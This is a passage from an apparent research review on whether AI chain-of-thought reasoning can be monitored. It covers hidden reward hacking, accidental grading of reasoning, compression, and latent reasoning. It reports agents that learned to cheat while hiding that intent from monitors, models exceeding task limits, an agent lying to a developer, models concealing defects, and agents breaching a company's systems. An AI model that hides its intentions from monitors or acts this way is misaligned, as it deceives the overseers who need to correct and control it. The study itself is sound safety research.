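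METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for this lower standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can reveal a plan even if it leaves out much of what shaped the plan.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two components of monitorability, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model assigned the scores, and several leading models scored high. The cheating agent's reasoning would also score well, since a reader could write the same dishonest function from it. The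 scores reflect how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

### What hard tasks force a model to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere give two reasons to expect that monitors can catch misconduct. They call these reasons necessity and propensity.

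The necessity argument starts from the fact that a transformer, the architecture most language models use, passes activations through its layers in one direction to produce each token. A later layer can send a result back to an earlier one only through a written token, which the model then reads as input. If each layer can carry out one step that depends on the step before, a model with 80 layers can do at most 80 such steps before it has to write a token. A task with 1,000 dependent steps then needs at least 13 passes, so the model must write at least 12 tokens along the way.

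For a monitor to be useful, people must also be able to understand what the model writes, and the worst harms must require this much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues defend the first condition by pointing out that models learn from vast amounts of human text and so tend to use written reasoning much as people do. They think the second is likely to hold for harms that take planning and concealment, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

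The count of 12 tokens does not measure what the tokens mean, and a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. OpenAI has not seen evidence of this in GPT-6 Astra, but Korbak and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning could move reasoning away from readable English, because it rewards right answers whether or not anyone can read the steps.

More seriously, a hard task forces a model to write out only some of its reasoning. The model could write out the technical part of an attack, which may look like routine engineering, while the purpose stays in its activations. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that some dangerous actions take hardly any reasoning and that there will be more of these as people trust models with higher-stakes work. An agent that can delete a company's records may need only one command to do so. Korbak and colleagues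 reply that developers should test whether monitors work on each new model and use monitoring alongside other safeguards.

### What models write without having to

The propensity argument is that models often write down their intentions even when they could act without doing so. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before they hacked or sabotaged, and one that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Researchers have also used the reasoning to find models that only pretended to share their developers' goals, and to trace a failed test to a bug in the test.

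In a real attack in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an outside investigation. He wrote that it would have been much harder without the transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). This is evidence that written reasoning helps people reconstruct an attack, which is easier than spotting one in time to stop it.

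The best evidence against relying on what models tend to write is Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, in which models almost never disclosed the shortcut they had learned. In the online discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one commenter argued that this result shouldn't greatly lower estimates of how much reading the reasoning can improve safety. Korbak and colleagues argue more specifically that tests of faithfulness mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write.

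That reply defends the necessity argument. A model can pick a hinted answer without writing anything down, so these cases are little evidence about whether it could carry out a long plan that way. The reply doesn't defend the propensity argument, which holds that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, because the models could easily have mentioned the shortcut but didn't.

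Propensity may also weaken in models that detect that someone is reading their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, mostly in tests where it is instructed to evade monitoring. This led to a public dispute, and TNW (2026) reports that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper.

### A calculation and a scruple

When a model critiques itself, it may have to write out some checks, but it can easily make others in its activations. If it is looking for a mistake in a proof of several hundred steps, it will probably have to write intermediate results, so the necessity argument applies. But it can easily recheck 17 × 4 without writing anything. Phan and colleagues found silent corrections, and many written checks barely affected the answer in Zhao and colleagues' tests. These results suggest that models often don't need to write short checks.

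Doubts about whether to act are usually short too. To notice that a server isn't on the list of permitted targets, a model only has to compare its next action with one line of its instructions. The architecture doesn't force it to write "this is out of scope". In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task before exceeding them, but an overseer could read those acknowledgements only because the model tended to write them down.

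The necessity argument applies more strongly when a model has to work around a safeguard. A model may consider stopping on ethical grounds, then continue, without writing any of this down. But if it needs many steps to get past an access control, its written plan will probably have to mention that control, and a monitor can detect this. An overseer therefore has more reason to expect a record of elaborate misconduct than a record of the model considering whether to stop.

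This makes written doubt much more informative than its absence. If the model writes that an action breaks the rules, the overseer has a reason to block it. If the model writes no such doubt, it may have seen no problem, or it may have seen one and left it out. Writing about monitoring in general, Korbak and colleagues likewise argue that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a monitor can catch some misconduct, but a clean transcript isn't strong evidence of safety.

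### When the monitor's verdict became a penalty

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their agent, a reasoning model related to OpenAI's o3-mini, was learning to write code to pass tests. It found two tricks that worked on many tasks, one of which was to end the program before the tests ran.

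GPT-4o, a weaker model that served as the monitor, caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The agent had often stated its intention plainly without being asked, as we would expect from the propensity argument. But these were two familiar tricks, and the agent had no reason to hide them from the monitor.

The team then trained the agent with a penalty whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A moderate amount of this training produced a more capable and better-behaved agent. With more of it, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing about its intention to cheat, so the monitor could no longer catch it reliably.

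A simple scoring rule shows why. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags its reasoning:

honest attempt that fails the tests = 0

cheating, with the intention written down = 1 − 1 = 0

cheating, with no intention written down = 1

When the agent can't solve a task honestly, training favours cheating without revealing it in the reasoning, because the penalty meant to discourage cheating applies to the text the monitor reads. If honest work also passes the tests, it earns the same 1 point, which may be why a moderate penalty can help.

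Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement in the model's behaviour by not training strongly on its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes models whose monitorability fell under direct pressure from a monitor, although further training restored much of it.

### Why ungraded reasoning may be more candid

The third premise is that reflection inside the reasoning gives overseers less than a separate critique would, and the same research provides the best argument against it. A separate critique is normally an output, and developers train outputs to please a reader. CriticGPT, for example, learned to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. Korbak and colleagues say this pressure affects even a chain of thought when someone prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, because that model has learned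 to look helpful and harmless in everything it writes.

A reasoning model's chain of thought can escape that pressure. If reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, it shapes the reasoning only through the reasoning's effect on that score. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning with activations in this respect, and conclude that it may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. The agent that special-cases 17 × 24 has good reason to tell the user that its function is finished, but its reasoning isn't addressed to the user.

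A separate critic that sees only the finished function may notice the odd rule for 17 and 24 and call it a bug, but it can't tell whether the agent was careless or dishonest. Its critique would be easier to find and file than one inside the agent's reasoning, and just as useful for a wrong calculation. For misconduct, an overseer could learn more from the reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that models are franker in their reasoning than in their answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models often acknowledged a hint only in their reasoning and almost never only in their answer. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that falsely told a developer it had not done something it had considered beforehand.

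Leaving the reasoning ungraded removes a reason for a model to hide things, but it doesn't reward the model for writing them down, as Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints shows. Reading the reasoning doesn't always help a monitor either. In a UK test reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a monitor missed more violations when it could read the full reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI doesn't explain why in its account of the test.

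It is also hard to keep training pressure off the reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change the reasoning as well. Korbak and colleagues describe a less obvious way that developers can add pressure. If they use a monitor to find and fix tasks that a model can cheat on, they remove only the kinds of cheating that the monitor can detect. Over several rounds of training, this could favour models that cheat without writing about it, even though no grader ever read their reasoning.

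The candour argument therefore holds only to the extent that developers keep a model's reasoning from affecting its reward. In 2026, two leading developers disclosed that they had failed to do this.

### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so.

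Redwood Research thinks that the larger error should have been easy to find. If someone inspects 100 random inputs to the reward function and 8% of them contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance of catching it is only about 1%. Redwood suggests a test that could run on a much larger scale, which is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

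Redwood's post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It ran a system it had built to detect such exposure on past training and found that some graders, the language models that score a model's attempts, had been able to read the reasoning. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood works on this question and still got it wrong, so other outsiders can hardly expect to tell from a model's reasoning whether a developer has graded it.

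OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done substantial harm. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that didn't, and the company's own measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that measure.

OpenAI showed an early draft of these findings to outside researchers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is a possible small, specific effect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down each time. Since 1.5% of all attempts were affected, that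 is 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip). The model might learn to leave out this one subject but otherwise reason as before, and OpenAI's general measure of monitorability wouldn't change.

The comparison of graders is too coarse to rule out that the reasoning swayed some scores. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with those that didn't about as often as two sets of graders with slightly different instructions might, so a disagreement in 1% of cases could pass unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed the score in 1% of the attempts where graders saw it, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been under training pressure, which may be more than in almost any published experiment on the subject.

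OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all of which put more samples under pressure than the released models had experienced. It found no substantial change in the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood considers this good evidence about those properties, but rare remarks about a model's goals might respond differently to training. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly have lost an early warning that the model had bad goals.

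For self-critique, a change in what models tend to write is more worrying than an improvement in what they can do without writing. Redwood thinks that training against the reasoning mostly causes the first and does little to cause the second on hard tasks. If so, a long plan would stay visible for longer than a brief doubt or an admission, because the model needs to write out the plan but not the doubt or admission.

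OpenAI has since made the separation part of its published guidelines for reinforcement learning. Automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning under these guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). OpenAI also calls for tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts, which would give an overseer a lasting record of reflection, much like the file a critique scaffold leaves behind. The company says it is still working towards the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) behind these guidelines.

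A ban on showing reasoning to graders would prevent accidental grading, but not indirect pressure on the reasoning. Redwood believes that indirect pressure may matter more than the small share of reasoning that OpenAI graded by mistake. New models often learn from the outputs of older ones and could learn to leave out the same things. Greenblatt also guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering, so training on their answers also affects their thinking.

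In November 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement to have six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, work inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the claims the team will assess, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to withhold confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

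## Pressure to shorten written reflection

Even a developer who keeps every grader from reading a model's reasoning can put pressure on it, because a program can count tokens without reading them. Developers do this deliberately to cut costs. The argument that cost-cutting will reach reflection early has three steps:

1. Every token costs money and time.
2. Most reflections leave the answer unchanged.
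3. Removing them costs little measured accuracy.

The first step is hard to dispute, and ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing to keep reasoning short. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a right answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. The second step fits what Kang and colleagues found, although many of the confirmatory reflections they counted only restated an answer. The third step depends on how developers shorten the reasoning and which problems they use to measure accuracy.

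### Penalties on length

The most direct method is to lower the reward for long attempts. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, do this only for problems the model can already solve. In the version used in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the model makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt earns

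reward = c − g × (ℓ − m) / (L − m)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length of the attempt, and m and L are the median and maximum lengths of the eight attempts. The fraction is set to 0 for attempts shorter than the median. The switch g is 1 if all eight answers are right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all eight attempts at 17 × 24 reach the correct answer, 408, with a median length of 200 tokens and a maximum of 600. An attempt of 200 tokens or fewer gets a reward of 1. One that rechecks a correct product and takes 300 tokens gets 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. One that writes 58 by mistake, then corrects it, and takes 400 tokens gets 0.5. Training therefore favours attempts that make no mistakes, but also attempts that skip the check or correct a mistake without writing about it.

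If one attempt had ended in 398, g would be 0 and length wouldn't matter. This rule protects checks that the model needs to get training questions right, but not sentences that only an overseer needs. It may not protect checks on other kinds of question either. After 200 steps of this training on science questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 77.9% to 58.8% on the AIME. The paper calls the effect of compression on performance slight, but this drop contradicts the third step.

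Milder pressure can be harmless or even helpful. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a penalty that reduces the reward for a right answer as its length grows, where α sets the penalty's strength. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) took small R1 models trained this way and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. The model trained with α = 0.05 used 40.5% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose by 3.4 points. The model trained with α = 0.4 used 50.2% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

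These penalties don't necessarily remove reflections first. Even at α = 0.05, the model's answers became longer on 6% of the questions in one set. In one example that Liu and colleagues examined, the trained model reached the solution sooner but then used more tokens reaffirming it. They concluded that a penalty on total length wasn't enough and that reflections needed a separate method.

### Removing the reflections

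Liu and colleagues call a reflection self-affirming if it only affirms what the model has already written. They noticed that the first word of such a reflection tends to be less probable than the first word of other reflections. When they reran the model from the same point, it often carried on without reflecting. They therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a threshold, a method that requires no training.

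Five models, each using its best threshold, produced outputs that were 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and their average accuracy changed by less than one point. At the highest threshold, 0.9, all five lost more accuracy on the hard problems of the 2024 AIME (1.6 to 4.1 points) than on average over four problem sets (0.6 to 1.1 points). Each model made only 240 attempts at the exam, so any one of these AIME drops could be chance, but it is less likely that all five are.

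The example that opens their paper also shows how a self-affirming reflection can be useful to a reader. A model has to count the ways to shelve three maths books and five English books so that each subject stays together. It writes "Wait", notes that the block of maths books can start in six positions, and confirms a total of 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320. In other runs from the same point, it goes straight to 4,320, so the reflection doesn't change the answer. That answer is wrong because four of the six positions split up the English books, and the right total is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. A reader checking the answer would need to question the assumption that all six positions are allowed, which the reflection puts in writing.

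Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, collected words that were frequent in one model's reasoning, including "wait", "but", "however", "check" and "verify", and made it almost impossible for models to choose any token containing them. On three mathematics competitions, QwQ-32B used 16% to 31% fewer tokens, and its accuracy changed by between −2.00 and +4.25 points. Some of the accuracy gains may come from the scoring, which counted an attempt as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing.

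The ban lowered accuracy more in other cases. Smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model lost more than 12 points on the 2025 AIME. On a test of reasoning about images, Kimi-VL used 60% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.50%.

A model can still check its work when words like "wait" are banned. On one problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both equations. Without the ban, it had worked through much the same algebra five times. An overseer would probably find the shorter version easier to read, but a search for "wait" would no longer find the checks. The ban also covered "but" and "however", two of the most common ways to begin an objection. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and length, so their results don't show whether models still wrote down their doubts.

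Developers can also train a model on compressed chains of thought. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model answers each problem eight times and the developer fine-tunes it on the shortest correct answer. Mistakes and their corrections take tokens, so the shortest answer will rarely contain them, and the model will see few examples of correction. Zhao and colleagues' pruning by True-Thinking Score at least selected steps by their measured effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues quote figures for a small R1 model in which fine-tuning reduced length by 16.7% and accuracy by 3.3 points, a worse tradeoff than with the mild length penalty.

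### What shortening does to monitoring

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, but training a model to write less does not necessarily make it harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They shortened each model's reasoning in three ways: cutting attempts off at a fixed length, putting a target length in the prompt and penalising any deviation from it, and rewarding right answers for being shorter than others to the same problem. They trained only on mathematics, but the models also wrote less on general-knowledge questions.

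They then gave the models information that might sway their answers, and had another model read only the reasoning and judge whether it had. The score combines how often this monitor catches an influence with how often it correctly reports none:

score = adjusted catch rate × √(correct clearances without the cue × correct clearances with it)

The adjustment is needed because a model might have chosen the suggested answer anyway. Suppose a cue raises the share of runs that end in answer D from 30% to 60%. The cue accounts for at least half of the D answers, so a monitor that flags half of them gets the maximum catch rate of 1. If it also clears 90% of the unaffected runs in both conditions, it scores 0.9. This score is lenient because the monitor might have flagged D answers that the cue didn't cause.

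Shortening the reasoning lowered scores only slightly when the cue was a user's own opinions or preferences. No model's score fell by more than 0.08, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains still opened with remarks such as "Since Greg is left leaning", which take few tokens.

Results were worse on medical questions, where Lewis-Lim et al. added a sentence saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the shortened models, but with a 512-token target they fell by more than 0.2 for all three, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Among answers that matched the cue, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning had ignored the cue in 40% of cases, up from 6% before the training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreement with its own conclusion, for example by writing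 that colleagues "correctly identify" the condition. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning still was. One model whose reasoning had been heavily shortened still wrote more than one whose reasoning had been lightly shortened, but it scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.83. An overseer therefore can't judge the loss from the length of a model's reasoning without knowing how much the model used to write.

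Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing how much a model's reasoning on one case helps others predict its answer on a similar case. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. Before training, one model diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels. After training, it still wrote that glucose was the main factor, but it diagnosed diabetes in about half of the patients with borderline levels and a quarter of those with normal levels, so its explanation was no longer a good guide to its answers.

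Two of the 15 settings shortened reasoning on the same model, Qwen3-8B, by 42% and 65% without reducing faithfulness, so brevity itself doesn't cause the loss of faithfulness. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) even reports that allowing longer reasoning during training may hold back improvements in monitorability. We can't infer much about agents from either result. Lewis-Lim and colleagues left out long tasks with hidden objectives because the models they could train weren't capable enough. They also mention an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese.

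### What average accuracy can't show

If shortening removes only decorative text, an overseer loses nothing and has less to read. But it may also remove rare corrections, as early stopping does, and rare admissions. Suppose that out of 1,000 chains, 20 contain a correction that fixes the answer and another 20 contain an admission that the model followed a professor's note. Removing every reflection would lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, which is easy to overlook. Removing the admissions alone would change no answers, so the loss wouldn't show up in accuracy.

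Developers can't reliably tell from reading a model's reasoning which parts had no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the steps that influenced an answer can be identified fairly well from the text when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right. Most of the text that developers want to remove comes from reasoning that led to right answers.

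Measurements in *Monitorability Is Trainable* indirectly test whether compression removes only inconsequential reasoning. The paper counts a stretch of reasoning as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Compression reduced gpt-oss-120b's average chain of thought on science questions from 70.8 sentences to 24.1. The consequential share went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error, whereas it should have risen steeply if compression had removed only inconsequential text. Compression therefore seems to have removed both kinds of text at a similar rate. However, the compressed chains are new texts rather than edited versions of the old ones, so the model may also have changed how it solved the problems.

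A better measurement would start from events that researchers can identify without relying on the reasoning, such as an error they inserted, a hint that changed the answer, or an agent's action outside its permitted limits. They would then compare how often the reasoning records such an event before and after shortening:

retention = P(recorded | event, shortened) / P(recorded | event, original)

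If retention stays near 1 for corrections, admissions and doubts, shortening has mostly removed text that an overseer could spare. If retention falls sharply while accuracy holds, the overseer has lost useful text and the average doesn't show it. For the medical cues, among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the cue, the share whose reasoning took up the cue fell from 94% to 60%, a retention of about 0.64. This figure is approximate because some of those answers would have been the same without the cue. Researchers could also measure the benefit of brevity by giving people the long and short versions for the same amount of time and counting the planted faults they find.

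The evidence so far suggests that shortening harms oversight, as part of the fourth premise claims, only when the compression is heavy. Mild shortening left most influences visible to a monitor. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether models admitted to these influences, and shortening may affect written corrections and an agent's doubts differently.

### Training reasoning to be informative

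Developers may be able to undo some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger (2026) reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. The model writes several chains and outputs for each question, and each chain earns, before an adjustment for the output's length,

reward = log P(output | this chain) − log (average P(output | chain) over all the chains)

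Suppose a coding agent writes four chains, and one of them states a plan to return 408 for the test case instead of fixing the function. The dishonest function has probability 0.8 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the others, for an average of 0.275. The chain that states the plan gets a reward of log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four chains were equally vague about the plan, the dishonest function would be equally likely after each, and the reward would be log 1 = 0.

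The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one. It concentrates on the least informative chains and limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain may change, which makes the model less likely to develop a private code. But informative reasoning isn't always readable. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had shown that information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract it.

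The team first made the reasoning of three models worse, then tested the method on them. For the compressed gpt-oss-120b, a language model scored legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Compression had lowered the average on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On the AIME it recovered only 24% of the loss, and accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still far below the original 77.9%. The size of the recovery is somewhat uncertain. In an appendix, the recovered model scores 3.465 on the science questions, slightly below the compressed model's 3.48 in the main text, presumably because the figures come from separate rounds of scoring.

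The second model had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding it from a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4%. The third had been trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that it would be shut down if a monitor detected this in its reasoning. After the new training, the share of cases in which it denied defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's catch rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

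In both cases the training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. The change in behaviour is welcome here, but a developer who wants only a clearer record can't count on the model to behave as before. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating in the coding test. All three models had deliberately induced faults, and the team hasn't shown that the method works on faults that arise naturally in stronger agents.

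The method also failed to reverse one side effect of compression, an increase in CoT controllability. This is a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought while still doing the task, and a model with more of it may be better able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. After adjustment for length, the original gpt-oss-120b followed such instructions 3.2% of the time, the compressed model 6.1%, and the recovered model 7.0% in the setting that recovered the most monitorability.

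*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a more targeted approach that trains models on pairs of prompts, one with a known influence and one without. One of its three methods directly rewards reasoning that lets a monitor detect the influence. Monitorability generally improved on both of the paper's scores, but the two scores could lead to different conclusions on individual tasks.

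## Checking in latent computation

Compression shortens the reasoning a model writes, while latent reasoning keeps intermediate steps unwritten in the model's activations. If the model checks its work there, an overseer has only the activations to interpret.

### How a model can reason without writing

In an ordinary model, each token enters as a list of numbers called an embedding. A forward pass sends the embeddings of all the tokens so far up through the layers. The last layer's activations at the newest position, hₜ, determine the next token:

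token probabilities = softmax(W hₜ)

next input = embedding of the chosen token

W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a 12-layer model, information passes through 12 layers for each token the model writes.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, changed the second line. Their method, Coconut, skips the token and feeds the activations straight back in:

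next input = hₜ

Hao and colleagues call each returned hₜ a continuous thought. With six continuous thoughts, a 12-layer model makes seven passes before it starts its answer, so information can pass through 84 layers without becoming text. They trained models to do this by starting with written solutions and gradually replacing the steps with continuous thoughts.

Recurrent depth adds layers to the computation of a single token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers embed the text (P), a block of four layers runs repeatedly (R), and two more layers turn the result into token probabilities (C):

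e = P(text)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

The state s changes on every loop, while the embedded text e stays the same and enters the block each time. Ouro, a family of models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loops its whole stack of layers, M, and receives the text only once, as h⁽⁰⁾:

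h⁽ⁱ⁾ = M(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

The table shows how many layers information crosses for each token.

| Loops (r) | Huginn (2 + 4r + 2) | Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters (24r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 96 |
| 8 | 36 | 192 |
| 16 | 68 | not tested |
| 32 | 132 | not tested |

Huginn's training used 32 loops on average and Ouro's used four. An overseer sees one token per row, however many layers produced it.

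Writing out a chain of thought also adds depth to a model's computation. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a chain of thought as essentially a looped model that generates one thought token per pass. But a token carries far less information than a latent state. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits, whereas the model's latent state at each position consists of 5,280 numbers.

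### What would count as a check

More computation can improve a looped model's answer even if the model never checks its work. Suppose researchers read off the answer the model would give to 17 × 24 after each loop. If they get 340 and later 408, the model may have computed 17 × 20 first and added 17 × 4 later. If they get 398 and later 408, the model has revised a state that would have led to a wrong answer, but it may have refined a rough estimate without detecting a mistake.

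A model could also keep looping until successive states agree. Agreement shows that another loop would change little, but the state can settle on the wrong answer, 398, as easily as on the correct one, 408.

Ouro has a learned version of such a stopping rule. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate outputs a probability λ of stopping there. The model stops once the cumulative probability passes a chosen threshold:

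P(stopped by loop n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

With gate values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the cumulative probabilities of stopping are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.8 stops the model after three loops. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to stop when another loop would barely improve the model's next-token prediction. Improvement stalls when the prediction is already right, but also when the model is stuck on a wrong one, so an early exit does not mean the answer passed a check.

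### Whether later loops fix mistakes

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read the predictions of eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first loop. Later loops mostly made the model more confident in the token already chosen, much as most written reflection confirms an earlier answer. The averages may hide rare but important revisions, because many tokens in any answer are easy to predict.

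Huginn was the exception, with only 33% of its answer tokens final after one loop. It took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. Its leading token changed about one and a half times per position, even though its state was settling. Harder problems generally didn't make the models revise more. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of mathematics problems.

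A change between loops may also make a prediction worse. To measure this, Olszowiec and colleagues had the models predict each next token of the prompt, where the right token is known. The smaller Ouro model did best at three or four loops, close to its training depth, and two extra loops lowered its accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. Versions of Ouro with further training on reasoning mostly did best after one or two loops and then got worse. Huginn improved steadily with more loops. Taking a majority vote across a model's loops never helped, so agreement between loops could not replace a check. This test measures how well the models predict the text of a problem, which may differ from how well they solve it.

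Safety results for Ouro are more encouraging. Zhu and colleagues gave the models 330 harmful requests and found that more loops led to safer responses, even at five to eight loops, which is more than the models were trained with. Harmful and harmless requests also moved further apart in the smaller model's activations. The extra loops may be revising an initial tendency to comply, but they could equally be improving the model's understanding of the request, and the refusal looks the same either way.

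A more direct test of correction is whether a model recovers when its state is damaged. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise where the loop begins. Noise fifty times the size of the state had little effect on Huginn and two similar models, but noise four times the size of the state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text. Huginn can recover by computing the answer again, because it starts from random numbers anyway and receives the text on every loop. Ouro's starting state holds its only copy of the prompt, which the noise destroyed. Neither result shows whether a model would detect an error in its own computation, such as getting 58 instead of 68.

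*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to train a model to correct errors in its latent computation. On each loop, there is a small chance that the training procedure replaces some of the values the model has already computed with wrong ones, which the model must find and repair to do well. This is the clearest case of latent self-correction by design, although training on artificial errors failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes in written reasoning.

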